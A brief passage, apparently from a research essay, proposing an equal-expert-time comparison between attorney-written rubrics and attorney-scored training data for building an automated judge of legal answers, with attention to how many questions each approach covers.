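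A fair test of the remedies would give each one the same amount of expert time on the same task. In 40 hours, for example, attorneys could write 20 rubrics at two hours each or score about 500 answers for training a judge. Other attorneys would then grade a shared set of new answers, and the researchers would see which judge's grades came closest to theirs. The researchers should also vary the number of questions, since 20 rubrics may be ideal for a benchmark with 20 questions but cover very few of the questions in a service that receives thousands.
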